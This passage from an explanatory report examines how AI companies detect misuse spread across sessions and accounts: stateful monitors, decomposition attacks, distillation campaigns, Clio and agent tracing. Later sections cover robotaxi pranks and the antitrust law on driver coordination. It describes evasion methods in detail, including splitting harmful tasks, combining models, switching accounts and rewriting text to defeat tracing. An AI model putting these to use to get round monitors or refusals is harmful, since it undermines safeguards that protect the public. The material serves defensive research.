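| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show how the stateful monitor benefits ordinary users. To catch 85% of campaigns, it would have to refuse about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations, while the standard monitor would have to refuse about 2,450.

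With a well-chosen threshold, the standard monitor caught more than half of the campaigns, because at least one request in each of those looked suspicious by itself. The paper's description of standard monitors as "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse is therefore an overstatement. Comparing accounts raised the share caught by about 11 percentage points at the same false positive rate. This makes it a useful addition to the per-request check, but not a replacement for it.

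Recall fell as harmless traffic increased, and the researchers report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large. A real service probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so these figures are likely optimistic.

The paper also reports that the stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. Its measured detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. But these figures come from settings with different false positive rates, and the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns while the standard one caught 68.3%. The measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so missing fewer campaigns improves a monitor's time even if it catches none sooner, and the 30% reflects both recall and speed.

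About 99% of requests took roughly as long as with the standard monitor, and most of the slowest 1% had to wait for the second judge.

### Two months of deliberate attacks

Six testers, who are among the paper's authors, then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and each request's cluster, which a real attacker normally couldn't.

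The researchers found two main weaknesses. Related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, so that no single cluster collected enough evidence to be reviewed promptly. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. In response, they changed the design to check each request against several related clusters instead of one, and to show the second judge only the most suspicious entries, without duplicates.

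The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the second judge directly, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also helped against ordinary *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into answering something it would normally refuse. People who write jailbreaks tend to try many variations, and these landed in the same clusters even when the testers switched user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early but then levelled off.

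The researchers conclude that stateful monitoring helps but "does not solve" distributed misuse. It works when the pieces of a task leave enough similar evidence and aren't lost among harmless traffic. An attacker who puts a lot of work into disguise can still finish parts of a task.

### Following one user across sessions

The stateful monitor has to infer which conversations belong together. A company that already knows which sessions come from the same user can skip this step. Two other research projects start with sessions already grouped by user, but neither links different accounts.

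*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this kind of monitor. It is a retitled version of the paper on covert adversaries that called detection from individual prompts impossible. The test needed questions that a weak model couldn't answer and a strong, safety-trained model would refuse, because otherwise an attacker wouldn't need to split them. Of 4,800 generated candidates, only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity passed every filter. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly, since it refused nearly all of them. An attacker who used a weak model to split the questions and combine GPT-5's replies got up to half of them right. The weak model alone did little better than guessing.

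The pieces were hard to recognise one at a time. Llama Guard, a model made for safety checks, had only a 60% chance of ranking a random harmful piece as more suspicious than a random harmless one, compared with 71% for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%.

A monitor that rereads a user's latest prompts can miss harmful ones if enough harmless prompts follow them. Brown and colleagues instead keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are, and ask a language model to judge them as a set. With this list, the larger of their two judging models improved from 71% to 86%, but the smaller one only from 76% to 79%. The model's ability to reason about the collected prompts therefore seems to matter as much as the memory. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.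 The 2026 stateful monitor keeps the same kind of list for each cluster of similar conversations instead of for each user.

A suspicion score may be a poor guide to what is worth keeping, since a harmless-looking piece can turn out to be essential later. *Magnet* avoids this by recording what a user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the AI's outputs and marks which components they contain, giving a row of zeros and ones, v. The user's inventory, V, combines the rows from all sessions:

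V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

A component counts as obtained if it appeared in any session. Suppose an attack has five components, and a user's first three sessions give 10000, 10100 and 00010, where each 1 marks a component that appeared. The inventory is then 10110, or three components out of five. If the company sets the threshold at half, it flags this user, although no session produced more than two components. Harmless or repeated sessions don't change the inventory.

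The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, a mix of real chatbot conversations and attacks they generated. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really were attacks, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
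| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision here is calculated from its recall and F1.) Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's recall is only three points higher than the second detector's, or roughly five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. The gap was wider when the researchers filled a user's history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the second detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

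The attack results show why a monitor needs to examine sessions together. The researchers tried two harmful tasks, phishing and an improvised weapon, on nine AI models, and counted an attempt as successful if it obtained at least half of the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Splitting the task made little difference for some models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

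Magnet recognises only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and its tests covered just two. It also relies on an attacker keeping a single user ID. The researchers suggest building inventories around something harder to get many of, such as a payment card or a device. Magnet could then combine accounts, but only those that another system had already linked.

### Is the monitor right for the right reason?

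Most of these results measure whether a monitor ever flags an attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures whether the monitor flags it at the right moment. The monitors in that study each read a single conversation, without linking sessions or accounts, but a stateful monitor starts with the same kind of judgement.

The researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including some in which a harmful task was split into innocent-looking requests. They marked a *harm window* in each harmful transcript, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window.

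The main monitors did well on split tasks by the usual measure, with a 90–96% chance of ranking a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most caught 78–96% of the harmful ones. But even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only about half the time, and the worst did so 14% of the time.

Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. This is a milder failure than it first seems, because an early flag still stops the attack. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found only one raised before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. Many of the others were on preparatory steps, and accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. But a monitor that reacts to preparation will probably also interrupt people preparing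 the same thing for legitimate reasons.

A second test supports this concern. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step, so nothing harmful happened. With most of the judging models tested, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. They were responding partly to how the conversation sounded. If a stateful monitor adds up scores like these, a cluster could look dangerous because several people asked about an alarming subject, even if the AI refused all of them.

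### Pieces that have nothing in common

Clustering by meaning works best when the parts of a task resemble one another. But a harmful project can also require information on several unrelated subjects, and an ordinary embedding would place those requests far apart. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model on thousands of harmful goals that other models had split into pieces. The model learned to place pieces of the same goal close together even when their subjects differed.

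This could also group innocent people who happen to ask about related things. TwinGate therefore checks with a second embedding model, which has not had this training, before treating a new request as part of an earlier attack. TwinGate uses no account names, internet addresses or session records, so switching accounts does not affect it. Both models are small and run while the AI is still processing the request, so they add little delay.

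Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on harmful goals it hadn't seen in training, mixed into a stream of unrelated requests. It caught more than 76% of them, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. These results aren't comparable with the stateful monitor's, which look much worse, because TwinGate was tested on questions and answers instead of long hacking tasks. The same three AI models split up the goals for both training and testing, so an attacker who splits them differently might be harder to catch.

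A later study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences, including adaptations of TwinGate and the stateful monitor. It found that none could stop attacks split across accounts with no detectable link while keeping wrongful refusals within a strict limit.

### When ordinary users look coordinated too

Distillation should be easier to detect than a split task, because a campaign sends many similar requests. In the cases Anthropic reported, payment details and other account data also helped connect the accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked how much a company could still detect if an attacker removed all those links and only the text of the requests remained.

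Khilar's monitor summarises each account's requests over a week as a profile of topics and compares it with normal traffic from the previous four weeks. It then searches for a group of accounts that all differ from normal in the same direction. Ordinary users also form such groups, for example when students with the same homework deadline ask about the same problems, or when a company sends templated requests from several accounts. So the monitor can identify a campaign only when no ordinary group looks equally unusual that week.

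This sets a limit that no cleverer method can remove. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability p must also flag those users with probability p, so it raises a false alarm in at least π × p of all weeks. If the company tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then:

p ≤ α / π

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the company can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. This applies the earlier argument about per-request checks to groups.

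Many campaigns don't look like ordinary users, however. Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chatbot logs, developed the monitor on one set of weeks, and then ran a single final test on 17 later weeks not used in its design. The monitor caught undisguised campaigns in 86–100% of those later weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that looked at accounts one at a time had caught almost none in the earlier weeks. In 50–96% of weeks, the best version also caught campaigns that mixed in ordinary requests.

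Some campaigns evaded every version of the monitor. Khilar trained a small AI model on the answers each campaign had collected. Answers from campaigns that escaped detection improved the model's math skills at most 42% as much as answers from an undisguised campaign. A monitor can therefore make distillation less worthwhile even when it doesn't catch the people responsible.

The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test, a far larger share than on a real service. Among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The monitor also can't detect why a group is asking similar questions. In one test, some customers were only using several accounts to measure the AI's performance, and the monitor flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged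 distillation.

When the monitor worked, it found only part of a campaign. In the development tests, nearly every account it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. When Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts, as a company might from payment records, a search for similar accounts found 96–100% of the total. That test assumed the company knew how large the campaign was, so the real figure would probably be lower. The result still suggests that text is more useful for extending a known group than for finding a new one.

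### Clio and later review by people

Anthropic has used a slower method on its real traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that groups conversations from many accounts after they have taken place. Claude first summarises each conversation, for example by describing the task the user wanted done. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into clusters. Claude then titles and describes each cluster, and arranges the clusters into broader categories that staff can browse. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, the tool assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

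Clio differs from the other monitors in that nobody has to decide beforehand what misuse looks like. Staff look for clusters that seem odd, and a few authorised reviewers can then read the conversations and check the accounts behind them. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse that Anthropic found this way:

- Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam.
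- Many accounts were using an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one violation of this kind, and removed these because they were coordinated.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission.

The first case is an almost pure example of permitted requests that add up to misuse. It also shows an advantage of grouping by meaning, since the wording in several of these cases varied enough that a search for identical text would miss them.

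Anthropic didn't take automatic action based on Clio's clusters, according to *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the tool. This protects users who end up in a suspicious cluster by accident, but it means Clio can't stop a request as it happens. That matters more for a break-in that takes a few hours than for a spam network or a distillation campaign, which may run for weeks. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and reports that three outside research institutions ran their own studies with it that year.

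The three cases are better evidence than a simulation that the method works on real abuse, but they don't show how much it misses, because nobody knows how many other networks were active at the time. The networks Clio found were also the easiest kind to group, because their accounts kept making similar requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent. They also warn that it isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects only patterns that recur across many conversations.

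## What does aggregate monitoring miss, and what can fill the gap?

Aggregate monitoring misses coordinated groups that are small compared with the traffic around them. Suppose people in a city order an average of 400 robotaxis every ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 20. Fifty extra orders would raise the count by 2.5 standard deviations, but ordinary variation produces a rise that large nearly once a day. If all fifty came from a street that averages 0.1 orders every ten minutes, they would be unmistakable in that street's count.

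The company doesn't know in advance which street to watch, so it has to watch them all. If it checks 10,000 areas every ten minutes, it makes 1.44 million tests a day. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 0.62% of values lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an alarm set at that level would go off by mistake about 9,000 times a day:

1,440,000 × 0.0062 ≈ 9,000

Staff would need 150 hours to look at them, at a minute each. To get down to one false alarm a day, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 4.8 standard deviations. In an area with 400 orders every ten minutes, it would then take 97 extra orders to trigger an alarm, so a group of fifty would go unnoticed.

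The bell curve fits quiet streets badly, because the count there is nearly always zero. If orders arrive independently, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives these figures for 10,000 streets that average 0.1 orders:

| Orders in ten minutes that set off an alarm | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 137,000 |
| 2 | 6,700 |
| 3 | 220 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | one every nine days |

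An alarm at five orders would easily have caught the dead-end street prank. But real orders don't arrive independently. A dinner party that ends at midnight may need five cars at once, so there would be more false alarms than independence implies. Monitoring small areas also helps only when a group gathers in one of them. Fifty orders spread over fifty streets wouldn't jam any street, but they could still leave a neighbourhood short of cars.

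An AI service has no map to divide into areas, and its errors affect individual users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports a false positive rate of 1.47% in its test. At that rate, a monitor would wrongly stop 14,700 of a million innocent conversations. If another hundred conversations belonged to attacks and the monitor stopped them all, it would stop 147 innocent conversations for each harmful one. A stronger judging model than the small one tested might do better, but the false positive rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold before most of the stopped conversations were harmful.

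### Limits that a better threshold can't remove

Detectors such as CopyCatch and SynchroTrap rely on repeated matches, so they miss people who act together only once. Waymo could use its record of the San Francisco no-shows to recognise the same customers next time, but it had no such record when the orders came in.

Unrelated, innocent users can also produce the same activity patterns as a coordinated group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts, many of them active during the same short periods. Each account seemed to handle one task, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension. Employees at a small software company who worked the same hours would look much the same. But the accounts had also asked for help with phishing emails and with reading passwords stored in browsers, and their activity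 overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions described in a security company's report. Even with that outside evidence, OpenAI couldn't independently determine who was behind the accounts.

Some harm is invisible to every company because an attacker assembles it from several companies' services. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on a harmful programming task. The researchers gave the difficult but harmless part of the work to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker model that rarely refuses. One pair of models succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The benefit varied a good deal between pairs. Another weak model succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help. A third AI model judged whether each attempt had worked, so the percentages are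 approximate, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3% and 43%.

The company running the strong model received only harmless requests, and its own logs could not have shown the misuse. Even if it compared all its accounts perfectly, it would have the same limitation as a per-request check, because it would judge its share of the requests without seeing those sent elsewhere.

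Investigators have also seen real attackers combine services. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and had also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. A separate influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. In another case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malware, so the operator asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code instead and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI couldn't verify what happened off its platform, and it found no evidence in these cases that its models had given attackers new capabilities. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that the blind spot exists than that it has done great damage. OpenAI wrote in a later update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that threat activity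 is "seldom limited to one platform".

Finally, a company can link accounts only if it keeps and compares private data. The stateful monitor keeps suspicious conversations for this purpose, and many of them will come from innocent users because innocent conversations far outnumber attacks. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company running an AI system may choose not to store what users type, to protect their privacy. Such a company can't search last week's conversations for the rest of an attack. Deleting data after a few days is a compromise, but attackers can evade detection by waiting until their earlier requests have been deleted.

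### Measures that don't require finding the group

A company can sometimes prevent the harm without working out who is coordinating, or whether anyone is. The most direct way is to limit how much can happen in one place. If Waymo allowed no more than five waiting cars on the dead-end street, fifty orders could not jam it, whether they came from pranksters, Sybil accounts or wedding guests. Waymo would only need to count cars, without comparing customers or keeping their histories.

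The limit protects the street better than it protects the service. If each car waited five minutes for a customer who never boarded, five cars at a time would take 50 minutes to clear 50 false orders, and a neighbour who ordered last would wait behind all of them. Waymo could offer that neighbour a pickup point around the corner, which is a small inconvenience for most people but a serious one for somebody who can't walk far. A limit on one street also wouldn't have prevented the gridlock of 4 July, when cars got stuck in traffic across a whole district.

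Higher fees would make a prank more expensive, but most of the money would come from honest customers. Suppose 2% of them miss their car by accident, or 2,000 in 100,000 orders. Raising the fee from $5 to $50 would increase their total from $10,000 to $100,000, and the cost of the fifty-person prank from $250 to $2,500. If the fee started low and rose each time a customer missed a car, people who slipped up once would pay only the low fee, but so would the members of a group that acted once.

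A deposit that Waymo returned when the ride began would have a similar effect on people who never board. It would also burden customers who do board, because everyone would need $50 available before ordering. People with little money could lose access to the service even if they had never missed a car.

Slowing the software's reactions gives the company time to learn whether sudden demand is real. On a normally quiet street, Waymo could send five cars and hold the other orders until somebody boarded. If all five left empty, it could ask the remaining customers to confirm or cancel their orders. The prank would then have drawn about five cars instead of dozens. Thirty guests leaving a wedding would have to wait longer, since the later cars would set off only after the first had arrived. Waymo also stopped service on two blocks until morning. A half-hour closure that ended automatically unless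 the orders resumed would have stranded fewer residents.

The same idea would make it harder for drivers to raise fares by switching off their apps for a minute or two. If surge pricing began only after ten minutes of shortage, drivers would have to give up more working time to trigger it. But in a real shortage, passengers would wait ten minutes longer for the higher fare to attract more drivers.

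Limits on new accounts work mainly against a single person who pretends to be many. If Waymo let each new customer order only one car a day, fifty new accounts could still order fifty cars. The limit would have to apply to all new accounts together, for example by allowing them a total of three orders at a time on any one street. Visitors who had just installed the app would be the first to be refused a car, particularly near a hotel or a station. The rule would have made no difference if Walz's friends were already customers, and an attacker could get around it by opening accounts well in advance.

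In the robotaxi case, the limit by place is the best of these measures because it directly restricts the number of cars in the street. The others change people's incentives or allow more time to respond, and a determined group could go ahead anyway. But an AI company has no similar place to set a limit when someone copies its model or splits up a harmful task. It can limit how much each account uses, but how well that works depends on how many accounts one person can have.

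### One account for each person

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard it is to stop one participant from posing as many when nobody is in charge of identities. In the paper's model, participants know each other only through the messages they exchange. A newcomer can prove itself separate from the others only by doing something that a single participant couldn't do alone, such as solving a puzzle that uses up a computer's full power for a minute. Douceur proved four results about such tests:

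1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone, a machine a thousand times as powerful can have a thousand identities.
2. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can have any number of identities, because the same machine can solve one puzzle after another.
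3. If participants accept anyone for whom q existing members vouch, a group of q attackers can vouch for as many false members as it likes. A smaller group can do so too if it has enough computing power to obtain q identities.
4. If honest participants test newcomers at different times from one another, even a weak attacker can collect vouchers under different names. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 10, that gives the attacker 1,000 identities.

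A system without a central authority can keep out false identities only if its participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same moment, and each identity needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

Under this result, Waymo or Anthropic could still control Sybil accounts, because each company is a central authority over its own service, but it would need some source of identity beyond the accounts' own behaviour. Douceur points out that many systems rely on such a source implicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign the addresses, and a change in their rules can undermine it. Similarly, a service that checks phone numbers or payment cards depends on how easily a person can get another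 one.

An authority isn't a full solution either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for making sure each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive for a large system. The authority must also discover and cancel lost or stolen identities.

*Personhood credentials* would let many services rely on one such check. An issuer, such as a government, would confirm once that someone is a real person who doesn't yet have a credential. The person could then use cryptography to prove this to a website without revealing a name. In the more private designs, each website sees a different pseudonym, so it can detect when the same person opens a second account, but two websites can't combine their records to track that person.

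Requiring a separate credential for each account would be a serious obstacle for distillation campaigns that use 25,000 accounts. Attackers could get around it by paying people for their credentials, much as reseller networks already trade in accounts. People without identity documents might be shut out, and whoever issued the credentials would gain power over who can use the internet. The pseudonyms would also protect an attacker who uses several companies' models, because the companies couldn't tell that they were serving the same person. The fifty people in San Francisco could all have held valid credentials.

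### Tracing an AI agent to its account

A check that proves someone is human doesn't help when a person lets an AI agent act for them, as more and more users do. Chan and colleagues discuss identifiers that would tell a website whether it is dealing with an agent, and which one. They also consider monitoring agents live and logging their actions. They stop short of recommending that companies introduce these measures immediately, because the measures could put privacy at risk and concentrate power in a few companies. An honest company's agent would probably display its identifier, but an attacker has a strong reason to remove it.

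*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without its owner's cooperation. It starts from the problem that evidence is split between the victim, who sees what the agent does but not whose it is, and the AI company, which knows the account but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its own evaluation. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

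In their method, an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks AI companies to search their logs from around that moment. If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, an unusual reference number is enough. An exact search found every one that the researchers placed in a conversation. For an owner who rewrites incoming text, the researchers combined less conspicuous features, such as a caller's mood and manner of speaking.

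One test on simulated conversations planted five such features and counted a conversation as a match if it seemed to contain at least three. The search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 other conversations were going on at the time, that would be 150 false matches. With nine features and at least six required, the search found 79% and wrongly matched 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000. The matches therefore give staff a list to investigate, but they are much too weak as evidence to justify closing an account. Repeating the procedure would help, because few innocent accounts should match twice.

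An owner who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote messages to remove them cut the 96.4% to 19%. But in a related test, rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which an agent may need to do its job.

The method works only if the agent's model runs on a company's servers and the company keeps logs linked to accounts. It can't trace a model that the attacker runs privately. It also finds one account at a time, so a company would still have to look for the other accounts involved.

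In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose controlling how agents interact in the first place. They argue that safety work has focused on single AI systems and neglected what groups of agents might do together. In their proposal, agents would trade in markets with set rules, audits and reputations, separated from the open internet. A person would check an agent's output before it affected the outside world. The proposal mainly concerns future networks of much more capable agents. Its protections also depend on identity, because a bad reputation means little if an agent can return under a new name. Human approval would slow down every legitimate task, and it wouldn't stop a group like Walz's, whose members would each approve their own orders.

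### What companies can tell one another

Sharing information is the natural remedy if no single company can see the whole attack, and AI companies already do so to some extent. OpenAI reports that it passed relevant indicators from several malware cases to industry partners after closing the accounts. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information to detect distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft.

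The cooperation seems cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that fear of competition law had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation. Meserole said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The forum also leaves out start-ups and some large developers, so an attacker can move to a company that receives no warnings.

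The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Companies can compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from text, to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one word changes the hash, so comparing hashes works for campaigns that repeat a template but not for a task split into different pieces. To find split tasks, the companies would have to share something closer to the conversations themselves.

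Privacy law can permit such exchanges. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but a company has to show that the sharing is necessary, that it shares no more than it needs to, and that its interest isn't outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. A list of accounts closed for proven fraud is fairly easy to defend on those terms, but sending a competitor thousands of conversations because a few might be part of an attack would be much harder. The same requirements apply to a hashed email address if the recipient can still match it to a customer.

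Competition law is less settled. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't impede legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Their policy didn't bind private plaintiffs or state courts, so some uncertainty remained. In 2015, Congress passed a law that explicitly protected such sharing, but Just Security argues that it doesn't cover the newer AI risks. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026, they asked for public comments on what new guidance should cover, with data sharing as one possible topic.

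A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks, provided they can prove they acted in good faith and they limit other uses of the information. The Just Security article supporting the bill was written by people who had developed an earlier proposal of their own, so it may overstate how much current law prevents such sharing. The bill covers distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, along with dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. It would probably not protect companies that wanted to warn each other about a network of fake dating profiles.

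The bill would also protect agreements to delay new AI models, which are far more controversial. Most of the competition experts asked about agreements to slow down AI for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Warning a competitor about a fraudulent account restricts competition much less, especially if each company then decides for itself whether to act. The two questions may be easier to settle separately.

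Companies can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing what they find, which also reaches the small firms the forum leaves out. A public report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an influence operation on Claude to one OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT the year before. But attackers can read public reports too. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out.

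## When does coordinated use count as misuse?

A monitor can show that accounts act together, but not that they are doing anything wrong. A strike, a boycott and a fraud can all leave the same pattern in a company's logs. Platforms, regulators and courts mostly use four tests to tell them apart:

1. **Identity:** do the participants mislead anyone about who they are or how many they are?
2. **Truth:** do they make false statements?
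3. **Harm:** who bears the cost?
4. **Rules:** does the operator forbid what they do?

The tests often disagree, even about simple cases:

| Test | Drivers who log off together | Customers who protest through reviews | Residents who report false accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One real account each | Honest, unless someone posts from several accounts | Honest, if each uses one account |
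| Truth | Disputed | Opinions are sincere, invented visits are not | False |
| Harm | Riders pay more or go without | The business may lose customers | Some drivers may avoid a clear street |
| Rules | Uber and Lyft forbid it | Depends on the site and the subject | Very likely forbidden |

The drivers' entry for truth is disputed. A driver who is offline really isn't taking customers, but the software treats the missing drivers as a shortage, and the drivers want it to. Whether that counts as a lie depends on whether switching off an app is a statement.

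Harm alone is a poor test of misuse. An honest report of food poisoning can cost a restaurant more than a dozen invented complaints do, and a lawful strike is meant to cost somebody money. Coordinated use can also deceive without causing harm. The researchers who sent 1,000 simulated cars down an empty Texas road deceived Waze about both identity and traffic, but they took care that nobody was there to be harmed.

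The operator's rules are the easiest test to apply, but the operator writes them and often has a stake in the result. Uber and Lyft, for example, are parties to the dispute over drivers' pay. Valve has changed which complaints it considers off-topic, so the same protest could fail the test one year and pass it later.

The identity test is the most useful for a monitor because it doesn't require an opinion about the cause. In the dispute over distillation, for example, people who disagree about who owns a model's answers can still agree that using thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive. But the test doesn't help with cases where real people coordinate openly, and the drivers are the hardest of these.

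### The case for the drivers, and for the riders

The drivers mainly argue that they earn little and have no other way to bargain. Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, cites a median gross pay of $21.92 an hour from Gridwise, a company that sells software to gig workers. That figure leaves out waiting time and the cost of the car. The Rideshare Drivers Union, which campaigns for higher pay, estimates that drivers in California take home about $6.20 an hour. Neither source is neutral, and the true figure must vary a lot between cities. But as independent contractors, the drivers have no federal minimum wage and no federally protected right to organise, so a driver who dislikes the rate can do little except refuse the work.

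The case against them is that riders pay, though riders didn't set the rate. The airport model described earlier gives an idea of how much. When the drivers in it coordinate, the fare rises from $16 to $27.14 and average pay from $12 to $14.39 an hour. With 160 drivers, those figures imply that the number of rides falls from 120 an hour to about 85:

160 × $14.39 / $27.14 ≈ 85

The remaining riders together pay about $945 an hour more, while the drivers gain only about $380. The difference is the lost fares of the 35 people an hour who no longer ride. Some of them will take a train, but late at night some may be stranded. The model's figures are partly invented, so the exact amounts mean little. The more reliable finding is that riders lose more than drivers gain if higher fares drive customers away.

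An ordinary strike also strands people, but a striking union usually tells the employer what it wants and stops when it gets it. Drivers who stage a surge make no demand and can repeat the tactic every evening. The surge therefore looks more like a price rise than a negotiation, and US law treats the two very differently.

### Price-fixing or a labour dispute?

US antitrust law generally treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so if they agree on what to charge, they risk the same liability as competing manufacturers who do so. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Hafiz on an Institution-Focused Labor Exemption*, 2026), the law professor Hiba Hafiz writes that gig workers who organise could face injunctions, triple damages and criminal penalties.

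Antitrust law exempts employees who act together. Hovenkamp (2026) writes in *Antitrust and the Labor Cartel* that a union "operates as a cartel", but Congress decided that the social interests were different. Employers had used the Sherman Act of 1890 to break strikes, so Congress protected labour organisations in the Clayton Act of 1914. Courts read that protection narrowly, and Congress widened it in the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which covers any "labor dispute", whether or not the two sides are employer and employee.

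Courts have had to decide what that means for people who work for themselves:

- In 2022, a federal appeals court held that 37 Puerto Rican jockeys could refuse to race for better pay, even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling only their labour.
- In 1942, the Supreme Court refused the exemption to fishermen who bargained together over the price of their catch. They were selling fish.
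- In 1970, another appeals court refused it to truckers who owned their trucks, because they were demanding more profit from their equipment, not a raise for the driver.

Uber drivers supply both labour and a car, so they fall between the jockeys and the truckers. Hovenkamp considers their position unresolved. Hafiz points out that the court in the jockeys' case gave no principle for deciding when a dispute about wages becomes a dispute about prices.

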